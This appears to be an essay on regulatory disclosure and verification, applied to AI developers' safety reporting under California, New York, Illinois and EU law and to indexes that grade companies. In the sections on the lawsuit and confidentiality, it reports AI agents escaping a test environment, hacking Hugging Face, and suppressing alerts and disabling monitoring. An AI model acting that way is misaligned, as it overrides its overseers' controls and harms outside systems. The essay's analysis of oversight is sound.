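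Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether disclosure was a sign of good conduct among facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. On average, facilities that disclosed a violation and committed to regular internal audits went on to have fewer accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, and regulators inspected them less often.

When Toffel and Short separated the facilities by their past records, they found strong evidence of both effects only among those with clean records. In the abstract of the later version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they report improvements among disclosing firms without limiting the finding to those with clean records. A regulator would be wise to consider the earlier result before rewarding a facility with a poor record with fewer inspections.

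The companies chose whether to take part, so some may have been planning to improve anyway. The toxic release figures also come from an official inventory that companies fill in themselves. An inspector could be more confident in the improvement if measurements at the factory fence showed the same decline.

The violations that companies disclosed also tended to be small. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared them with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations more often involved failures to report and less often involved emissions. Companies may have hidden the serious cases, or internal audits may be better at finding reporting failures than emissions violations.

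Another possible explanation is that the policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm and repeats of recent violations. A company gets no discount for reporting these, so under Kaplow and Shavell's condition we would expect it to stay silent unless detection were nearly certain. The EPA had good reasons for not forgiving serious harm, but the exclusion makes the number of disclosures a poor measure of how much wrongdoing the policy uncovers.

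EPA staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed a violation, while another said that a mistake in one area probably meant mistakes in others. If companies expect inspectors to react like the second one, disclosing will look less attractive than the official penalty discount suggests.

### Random checks, targeted checks and continuous presence

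Random checks suit a long list of similar items when the checker has no reason to suspect any one of them. Whoever submits the list has to keep every entry accurate because any of them could be checked, and the checker can calculate how much evidence a clean result provides. The OPCW uses weighted random selection for some industrial sites, so riskier plants are more likely to be inspected, but any plant could be chosen.

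Targeted checks are better when there is specific evidence. Inspectors went to the Iraqi barracks because of the images, and random draws from a list of declared nuclear facilities would not have led them there. Targeted checks can also look for omissions from the report. But finding nothing at one suspicious place reveals little about the others, and if inspectors follow only tips, they will never inspect a careful offender who leaves no clues. Most regimes should therefore reserve part of their budget for random checks even when they have plenty of leads.

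Keeping inspectors on site continuously is worth the cost when the facts can change between visits or when nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. For example, an inspector who arrives a month after chemical weapons were reportedly destroyed sees only an empty store and can't tell whether the weapons were incinerated or driven away. Evaluators embedded in an AI company would have a similar advantage over auditors who come once a year. Where little happens between visits, seals and cameras can provide much of the same assurance for less money.

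In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, confessions save a regulator money if it would otherwise have to examine offenders one by one, but save little if it relies on officers posted to watch everyone. For example, a police force needs about as many officers at a junction whether or not some drivers announce that they intend to turn illegally. Continuous presence also covers only the places where the inspectors are. OPCW staff watched Syria's declared weapons leave the country, but the undeclared bombs and rockets were elsewhere.

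## What AI developers must disclose and what they disclose by choice

Laws in California and the European Union require AI developers to report on the dangers of their most capable models. Similar laws start to apply in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Developers also publish safety documents by choice, some of which now meet legal requirements. None of the American laws gives officials a routine right to inspect a developer's premises, such as nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have, so readers depend mostly on what the developer writes.

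The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
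| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | As in California, plus a list of developers that have filed a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model reports where needed |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | As in California | As in California | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
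| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General for incidents | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

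### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the oldest of the state laws. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

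A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could cover the subject of outside assessors, for example, by writing that it hires them only when its own staff want a second opinion.

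The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anyone comparing a system card with a framework therefore needs the version that applied on the day of release. A company that loosened a threshold on 1 March and released a model on 10 March could wait until 31 March to publish the new wording.

Every developer under the law must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need contain little more than the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing this information meets the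 requirement.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows most of the wording of California's SB 53 but gives officials more control. A California developer can choose any reasonable schedule for reporting internal risks, whereas New York's new office must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule. The office can also consider adding reporting requirements through regulations.

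Illinois became the third state to use this template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual outside audit and requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to help others verify claims about models. A researcher could then collect the same entry from every developer's report automatically, though the companies might have measured different things.

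The Illinois Act delays the framework until January 2028 but does not delay transparency reports, which must summarise assessments made under the framework. For its 2027 reports, a developer would presumably have to use the framework it wrote for California or New York.

### Reports to the European Commission

In the EU, developers give more of the detail to a regulator. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A code of practice sets out how they can do this. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally before release. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

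METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on that chapter. The framework's risk assessment covers identifying risks, analysing them, and deciding whether they are acceptable. Much of this would also fit into a California framework, so a developer can start from the same text for both.

These providers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 and has sent its first binding requests for information. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission can therefore ask for information that a developer left out of its report. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

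The maximum fines also differ greatly. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU maximum is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.01 per cent of revenue. In New York and Illinois, the charge for not filing a disclosure statement comes to $365,000 a year. The state fines are unlikely to worry a large developer much, so bad publicity and the threat of a bigger lawsuit probably matter more. In all three states, the penalties for missing or false safety reports apply only to large developers, although smaller ones also have to file some of the reports.

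### Who has to file, and who has filed

The Mine Ban Treaty has a public list of members, so anyone can work out how many reports are due, but SB 53 does not require California to publish a list of the developers it covers. In practice, each company initially decides whether the law applies, because it knows how much computing power it has used.

The total includes later work on the model. If a first training run takes 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer uses another 0.3 × 10²⁶ on improvements, the model crosses the threshold. Outsiders can estimate these figures but rarely know them. Companies that rent out computing power could help, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would have covered computing providers too.

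The revenue test can leave out a company with a very capable model. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million in 2026, then trains a model above the threshold and earns $2 billion in 2027. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, the start-up does not count as large until January 2028. Until then, it can release the model with only the product-label version of the transparency report.

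From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company or model falls under the law.

New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The statements give a company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about the safety of its models, so a developer could appear on the list without having published a safety framework. A developer missing from the list may have broken the law or not be covered by it, and the list will not show which. The EU has a better basis for counting, because a provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the systemic-risk test. The Commission can also designate models itself, and it must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

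Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, and was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The submission rate for frameworks depends on how many companies SB 53 covers. It would be 100 per cent if the law covered only those five, and 63 per cent if it covered eight and the other three had published nothing.

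A perfect rate would not mean the frameworks were good. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Without a numerical threshold, a reader can't easily tell whether a company has kept its promise to stop at a certain level of danger.

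### Voluntary schemes

Before these laws, most safety disclosure rested on promises. The main voluntary schemes carry no fines of their own.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What they publish | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments (2023) | Seven companies at first, later others | Reports on the abilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models | With each release |
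| Seoul commitments (2024) | Sixteen companies at first, later 20 | A safety framework | February 2025 |
| OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process (2025) | Any AI organisation that chooses to | Answers to a common questionnaire, on the OECD's website | Set by the scheme, with updates |
| System cards and risk reports beyond what the law requires | Individual developers | Test results and risk assessments | Set by the company |

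Companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. No office collected the promised reports or checked them against a common form. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some states later adopted the same threshold.

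The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a specific document. Twenty companies had joined by December 2025. Twelve of them had published a safety framework by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The count came ten months after the deadline, so it doesn't show how many companies met it.

The twelve frameworks do not all cover the same dangers. METR found many common elements but noted that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, not only catastrophic ones. A reader comparing two companies on biological weapons, for example, may find a detailed threshold in one framework and very little in the other, even though both companies have published frameworks.

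The OECD scheme deals with part of this problem by asking all participants the same questions. It grew out of the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers. The answers describe how an organisation manages risk in general, so they are much more useful for comparing procedures than for judging whether a particular model is safe.

The state laws have changed the consequences of breaking some voluntary promises. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic praised the law for preserving developers' flexibility in how they carry out safety measures, but that flexibility also makes their frameworks harder to compare.

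Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer that breaks a commitment in a framework published under SB 53 can be fined. The law sets no fine just for breaking a promise made elsewhere, though it bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk wherever they appear. Checking which document contains a promise is therefore useful before relying on it.

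### What the statements in a system card mean

A system card mixes measured results, judgements and promises, often in the same paragraph. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and SB 53 treats them differently.

Anthropic's staff used their judgement to place Claude Opus 5 in category CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons. They weighed the test results against thresholds the company had written and decided which side of each threshold the model fell on.

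The measured results are the scores and observations that such judgements are based on. Readers also need to know the test conditions, such as the token budget that Anthropic had to correct in its card for Claude Opus 4.8.

The promises mostly come from the developer's safety framework. Under them, a higher category than CB-1 would bring different safeguards, so the decision to place Opus 5 in CB-1 has practical consequences.

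The invented developer that tested its model on 40 dangerous tasks illustrates the distinctions. Its system card might contain these four statements.

| Statement in the card | Kind | What would show that it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model solved 12 of the 40 tasks." | Measured result | Test records with a different score |
| "The model would give a would-be attacker little useful help." | Judgement | Evidence of substantial help, though experts may disagree about how much is "little" |
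| "We will not release a model that solves more than 20 tasks." | Promise | The release of a model that solved 26 |
| "Our staff monitor every test." | Claim about current practice | A test that nobody was watching |

Under SB 53, a developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its models' catastrophic risks or how it manages them, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This exception could excuse an honest mistake in a score, but it will probably protect judgements most often, because a developer can point to experts who agreed with them. If the promise about 20 tasks is in the company's SB 53 framework, the company could face a fine for releasing the stronger model even if the card describes it accurately.

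The statement about monitoring is a claim of fact, though readers may pass over it because it sounds like a description of company policy. A similar claim is now part of a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

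No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit appears to single out the company. The Los Angeles Times' report on the lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), refers to public nuisance and to the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question. A misleading safety assurance could therefore cost a developer far more than the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

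### What officials see and the public does not

The public documents mainly cover released models. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a transparency report about it. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental versions of its models when they attacked Hugging Face, so the law probably required no public report on those versions at the time.

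A large developer instead sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The Office of Emergency Services' page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers can submit these summaries confidentially. The summaries, incident reports, and employees' reports about dangers or violations are all exempt from California's public records law.

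There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. An assessment might explain how a model disabled the software that monitored it, which could help someone make another model do the same. It might also describe an unreleased product that competitors would like to know about. The California Legislature added that publishing these reports could hinder the response to an incident.

Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The next month, California's attorney general cited that disclosure in his complaint, according to the Associated Press. Citing it may be entirely fair to OpenAI, but a lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Kaplow and Shavell's model also predicts less disclosure when self-reporting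 has worse consequences.

Keeping a report confidential may not protect a company from a lawsuit. In New York, the office that receives these reports must consider passing them to the attorney general where appropriate. Developers who expect this may be as guarded in a confidential summary as in a public one. Confidentiality would then deny the public access without making developers much more candid.

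Confidentiality does the most harm by preventing outsiders from contradicting false claims, since they cannot dispute what they have never seen. Landmine monitors could test Ukraine's denial that it produced mines only because the denial was public. An AI company might confidentially tell California that none of its internal agents has ever left its test environment. If one of those agents had entered a university's server, an administrator there would have good evidence against the claim but no reason to think anyone needed it.

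Officials then have to do the checking themselves, but under SB 53 they receive only a summary of the assessment of internal risks. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not these summaries. It expressly lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature or the federal government, but does not mention the summaries. New York's law lets its office share summaries with other government bodies. In the EU, the AI Office receives a fuller report and the Commission can demand more, so confidentiality is less of a problem there, provided that the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read what it gets.

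Obtaining missing details later can be slow. At the start of October, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a legal demand for information about cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. The Vanguard USA reports that, in the lawsuit six weeks later, the state complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack.

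SB 53 also lets developers remove passages from the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of information it removed and why. A useful note might read, "We removed two paragraphs that name the materials used in the biology test, because they could help someone produce a pathogen." If the developer cited only "security reasons", readers could not tell whether it had removed dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result.

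Some facts about the confidential summaries could be made public at little risk. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, but the law does not require it to cover the internal-risk summaries. Outsiders can see more about confidential filings under the Arms Trade Treaty, including how many states have filed an initial report and how many of those reports are not public. California could similarly publish each developer's name, the date of its latest summary, the period it covers, and when the next one is due. This would reveal no technical secrets and would show when a developer had stopped reporting.

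## Checking an AI safety disclosure from public documents

Anyone can check part of a system card by breaking it into separate claims and looking for evidence on each one in the card itself, the developer's safety framework and earlier cards, and anything independent testers have published. This will show which claims have support and what is missing from the rest, but not whether the model is safe.

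### The procedure

1. Save a dated copy of the card and of the framework that applied on the day of release. Then write out every claim as a separate sentence. "We tested the model for biological and cyber risks and found neither concerning" contains four claims, because it reports two tests and two results.
2. For each claim, note the metric, the exact model version, the test set, the conditions and the threshold. Leave a blank where the card gives no answer.
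3. Compare the claim with the framework and with the same entry in earlier cards. Look for reworded thresholds and for tests that have disappeared.
4. Search for results from people the developer does not control, and make sure they tested the same version of the model.
5. Grade the claim, and write down what evidence would change the grade.

In an invented example, a developer's card states that its model solved 12 of 40 dangerous tasks. The threshold is 20 solved tasks. Readers can't tell from this statement whether the testers used the final version of the model, which tasks they set, or what tools the model had. The missing information about tools matters most, because the same model solved 26 tasks, which is above the threshold, when engineers gave it better tools.

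A published test set makes a result easier to repeat, but the model may have seen the questions during training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Overlap would make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous skills, and safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

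The test also has to match the claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends comparing what the developer claims with what it tested. One of its examples is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that developers often cite as evidence of "reasoning". An outsider can confirm the score by rerunning the questions, but that doesn't confirm that the model reasons like a graduate student, so the list should have separate entries for the score and the conclusion.

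Four grades are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | When to use it |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | Evidence that the developer does not control agrees with the claim |
| Repeatable | The card gives enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test, but nobody has published a result |
| Uncheckable | Public evidence cannot settle the claim |
| Contradicted | A document, test result or event conflicts with the claim |

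A claim graded uncheckable may still be true, but a reader would have to ask the developer for the missing detail or leave the claim to an auditor with inside access.

### Two claims from Anthropic's system cards

The token limit in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 is a specific claim about a test condition that could affect the score, and outsiders can check it. The card originally gave a limit of one million tokens, which outsiders had no obvious way to test until Anthropic changed it to an unlimited budget. Anyone who had saved the first version could then compare the two.

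The original claim is therefore contradicted. Anthropic had no apparent reason to invent a mistake, so its correction is good evidence that the original claim was wrong. It is weaker evidence that the corrected claim is right, since only Anthropic has vouched for it. A checker should grade the corrected claim as uncheckable until someone outside the company has seen the test records.

It is much harder to check Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 belongs in category CB-1, below the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Staff made that judgement by weighing several results rather than using a single metric. Developers have good reason to keep some of the test questions secret. An outsider who repeated the tests on the public model might also run into safeguards that Anthropic's own testers could switch off.

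Other documents help a little. Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, so a reader first needs to find out which wording the staff applied. In June, Anthropic said its decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 was much less clear than earlier ones. If independent tests showed that Opus 5 has less biology knowledge than Mythos 5, its lower category would look more plausible, but the doubt about the Mythos 5 decision would apply to it too. MCNAIR's outside review doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerned Mythos 5.1.

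An outsider cannot check the claim about Opus 5 from public documents alone. They would also need the test records, the instructions given to the human testers, and a statement of what result would have put the model in CB-2.

### How many claims outsiders can check

Two studies have graded claims in this way on a larger scale, though both are small. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* uses a six-field reproducibility rubric to grade whether a reader could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with it. Only about 13 claims (21 per cent) were directly verifiable. The others failed mostly because their wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or outsiders lacked access to the setting in which the developer ran it.

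"Directly verifiable" corresponds to "repeatable" in the table above. It means a reader could check the claim, so the study does not show that 21 per cent of the claims are true or that 79 per cent are false.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and an easier standard, grading 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. It rated 38.1 per cent as well supported, about 42 per cent as in between and 20.1 per cent as unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated.

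Mahule's claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone who uploads a model can write its card, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many companies' models. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the largest developers' own system cards. Chaudhury's sample is closer to those documents but small. Even if he had drawn his 61 claims at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 33 per cent.

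How the claims were chosen may matter more than the sample size. Chaudhury took an average of 3.8 claims from each document and Mahule about 4.5, but a long system card contains far more. Someone who picks the boldest claims will probably find less support than someone who picks routine test scores.

Both studies also depend on the grader's judgement. Each has a single named author, and neither abstract reports how often independent graders agreed. Mahule estimates the share of claims that were well supported at between 33.5 and 42.8 per cent, a range calculated by repeated resampling. This range accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for a grader who was consistently too strict. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists both studies on its website, but listed papers may have had anything from full peer review to the lighter review of a workshop.

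The studies are still useful as a warning. They used different documents and different standards, and in both of them most claims fell short.

### Whether companies kept their White House promises

Checking a promise is slightly different, because the checker has to decide what would count as keeping it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published at a peer-reviewed conference on AI and ethics.

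The study scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which split up the eight commitments using their own words. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. The study ignored leaks and press reports, so each company could control its score by deciding what to publish.

Two of the researchers independently graded all 480 combinations of company and indicator and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, and the actual rate was roughly midway between that and full agreement. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague promises, such as "protecting children".

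OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The study's reported average is 52 per cent in the conference's online record, 54 per cent in the proceedings abstract, 53.3 per cent in the results section and 53 per cent in the preprint's abstract. The individual company scores printed in the proceedings average 52.5 per cent. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

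The discrepancy over model weights is larger. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent for the commitment to secure them, while the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The higher figure is impossible. There were three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the other five could earn at most ten points, or 20.8 per cent. The figure of 17 per cent fits the scores reported for individual companies.

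A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public description, so neither figure measures how well companies protect their weights. Companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and describing defences in detail could help a thief. Still, for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm.

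Some high scores are equally misleading. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically.

### Indexes that score whole companies

Most readers don't have time to grade hundreds of claims, so they rely on indexes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades how responsibly companies behave.

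The Transparency Index has 100 indicators, covering the data and computing power that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Researchers at Stanford and other universities contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, with help from AI agents whose findings they reviewed by hand. They also discussed the scores with companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more.

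The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition. Part of the fall may come from the index itself, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. Particular disclosures give better evidence of a real decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

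In October 2025, one of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google, which is one of the companies the index scores. Wan and colleagues disclosed this and said they had finalised the scores before he started. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani also worked on the White House study, so the two projects are not fully independent of each other.

The Safety Index relies more on expert judgement. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see whether a C reflects broad agreement or a split between Bs and Ds.

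The table sets some of the results beside those of the White House study.

| Company | White House promises (evidence to end of 2024) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | Safety Index (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group, average 36 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group | C |
| Google | 77% | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
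| DeepSeek | Not scored | Middle group | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | Bottom group, average 15 | F |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | F |

Small differences between letter grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.30 would have earned a C+. If the institute weighted every expert and area equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had one expert raised one grade by one letter.

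It is also better to read the Future of Life Institute's scorecard than the news about it. AFP's story on the index, published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the scorecard puts Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they took the last four places. They may have lost points for not answering, or they may not have bothered to answer because they had little to report. Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection is reasonable for indicators based on the assumption that a company controls how people use its model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta had also released open models and published one.

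### Accusations of broken promises

The Future of Life Institute, a watchdog group, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Its experts called this "moving goalposts". Some of the companies replied that whether they pause should depend on what their competitors do.

That answer has some merit, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the new promise is much harder to check. An outsider could see whether a company had paused after crossing its own threshold. To judge a promise that depends on competitors, the outsider would also need to know how far ahead the competitors were and what safeguards they used.

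A company that rewrites a promise before acting has weakened it rather than broken it. To tell which happened, a checker needs three dates: when the old wording took effect, when the new wording replaced it, and when the company released the model. Releasing the model first and rewriting the promise afterwards is much worse than the reverse.

The institute rated the quality of Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a person from criticising the company. Someone who read only the policy would not have learned about the enforcement.

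A complaint that a developer broke its framework should quote the clause in force on the release date, identify the conduct that conflicts with it, and include the developer's answer. Complaints based on vague clauses are easy to dispute. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards before "wide deployment", and the developer releases a model to paying customers without them. A watchdog could call that a breach, and the developer could answer that paying customers are a limited group. Both readings are possible, so it is more useful to conclude that the developer should define the term.

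The facts in a disclosure can be disputed, as well as its wording. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and OpenAI has replied that every major laboratory faces the same challenge. That reply may affect how much blame OpenAI deserves, but it does not show whether the assurance was true. A checker should record the claim as disputed until a court or an independent investigator has examined the evidence.

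### Do the scores reward paperwork?

Critics of these indexes object that a company can raise its score by writing better documents, without making its models safer. For example, if an indicator is based on whether a company describes its outside testing, the company can earn the point by adding a paragraph, even if the testing stays the same.

The indexes' own findings support this objection. Wan and colleagues report that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. In the White House study, the researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation there. Their rule was to credit constructive steps despite contradictory behaviour.

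IBM's scores varied widely depending on what was measured. In 2025 it got 95 out of 100 for transparency, the highest score in that index's history. Based on documents from a year earlier, it got zero for describing how it protects model weights. Both scores may be correct, but a buyer who took the 95 as a safety rating would be misled.

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the July 2026 Safety Index because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The index's evidence ended on 3 June, and the following month OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Broad testing is a strength, but it did not ensure that OpenAI could run the tests safely.

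Defenders of disclosure reply that even a paragraph written to earn a point on an index gives others something to hold the company to. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) make a legal version of this argument in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warning companies that regulators and litigants may now compare every transparency report with what the company tells investors, customers and the public. If a company exaggerates its testing to raise its index score, that claim could be used against it in court.

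The history of the Transparency Index also supports the reply. For the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Because AI21 Labs had once published its computing figures, readers could notice when it stopped.

A disclosure can be checked only if it is specific enough to be wrong. "We work with leading outside experts" would earn a point under a lenient rubric, but almost no evidence could disprove it. If a company instead wrote "An outside group tested the final model for ten days before release", the group could contradict it. Someone also has to do the checking. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data, and that laws should not demand unverifiable disclosures without setting up ways to support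 their verification.

On balance, the objection is right about total scores, though the reply holds for individual, precise claims. Index designers could reduce the problem by awarding points for claims that an outsider can test and deducting them when evidence contradicts a claim. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for voluntary commitments. They want each promise to specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, and they suggest that companies report publicly on their actions six months after signing.

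Stricter scoring has a drawback, because precise claims expose companies to more legal risk. A cautious lawyer may advise replacing a test result with a general assurance, which would make the card harder to check. An index can counter this by publishing the old and new wording side by side and taking away the point the test result had earned.

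## Auditing an AI developer with inside access

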